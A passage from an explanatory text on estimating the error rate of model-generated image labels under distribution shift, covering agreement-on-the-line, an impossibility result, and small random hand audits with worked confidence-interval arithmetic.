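with $a$ and $b$ taken from the agreement line. For satellite images, Baek and colleagues found $a = 0.954$ and $b = -0.121$. A network with a source accuracy of 60% then has a predicted accuracy of about 55% on the new images. The line through the actual accuracies gives about 53%.

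Users can also get a warning, without any labels, that the method won't work. On cancer tissue images and wildlife camera photographs, neither the accuracies nor the agreements lay on a line. A user who sees such scattered agreements can distrust the estimate.

The result is surprising because two networks could agree by making the same mistake. It was also tested on large groups of models, with 50 ImageNet networks in one test and at least 150 networks in each of the others, so someone with only one zero-shot model can't fit the line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the idea to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses. Shared mistakes are a particular worry with these models because many of them start from the same training data or even the same trained network.

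### Why no estimate works for every collection

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy reliably for every kind of distribution shift. Suppose aerial photographs of two towns look the same, with blue patches on many roofs. The patches are tarpaulins over storm damage in one town and painted metal in the other. A model that labels all these roofs "damaged" is right in the first town and wrong in the second. Any method that uses only the model, the source data and the unlabelled photographs must give the same accuracy estimate for both towns, because its inputs are the same, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

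Any estimate of the error rate on a new, unlabelled collection of images depends on an assumption about what has changed. A user might assume that images which look alike always have the same label, or that each class looks the same as before and only the mix of classes has changed. Garg and colleagues show that these two assumptions can imply different error rates for the same images. Testing the assumption requires labels from the new collection.

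### Checking 300 labels by hand

A small random audit avoids the problem. The user draws 300 of the kept labels at random and has someone check them, preferably by labelling the images without seeing the model's answers. If 15 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%. The standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{300}} \approx 0.0126$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Going two standard errors either way gives 2.5% to 7.5%. A more accurate formula for small percentages, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%.

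The calculation uses no confidence scores or source data, so overconfidence and distribution shift can't affect it. The size of the collection doesn't matter much either, since 300 randomly chosen labels are about as informative for ten million images as for ten thousand. At the labelling rates Griffin and colleagues quote for boxes, checking 300 would take 35 minutes and cost about $11.

With an interval this wide, a user who needs an error rate below 5% can't be confident of it after finding 15 errors, and would have to find no more than 7. Checking 1,200 labels and finding 60 errors would narrow the interval to about 4% to 6%. The errors may also share a pattern. If 12 of the 15 are roofs with solar panels, a better class description might correct this kind of error.

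Like prediction sets, an overall audit reveals little about errors in rare classes. If a class accounts for 0.5% of the labels, a sample of 300 will contain an average of 1.5 labels from that class and has a 22% chance of containing none. Even if every label in the class is wrong, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point.

Checking a separate sample from each class helps estimate that class's error rate. If 30 labels from a class contain no errors, its error rate is probably below about 10%. With 200 classes, that means 6,000 checks, so a user may want to do this only for the classes where errors would matter most.

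Even checking the model's labels doesn't reveal the images that should have had a label but didn't get one. A check of YOLO-World's labels for the driving scenes would find no rider errors if there were no rider labels to check. To find missing labels, the user has to sample images from the whole collection, including those the threshold removed, and label them from scratch. As with the unsafe posts that a filter misses, finding enough rare objects this way can take thousands of labels. If the model labels some riders at very low confidence, searching those discarded labels first will turn up examples faster, but it can't show how many riders the model missed entirely.
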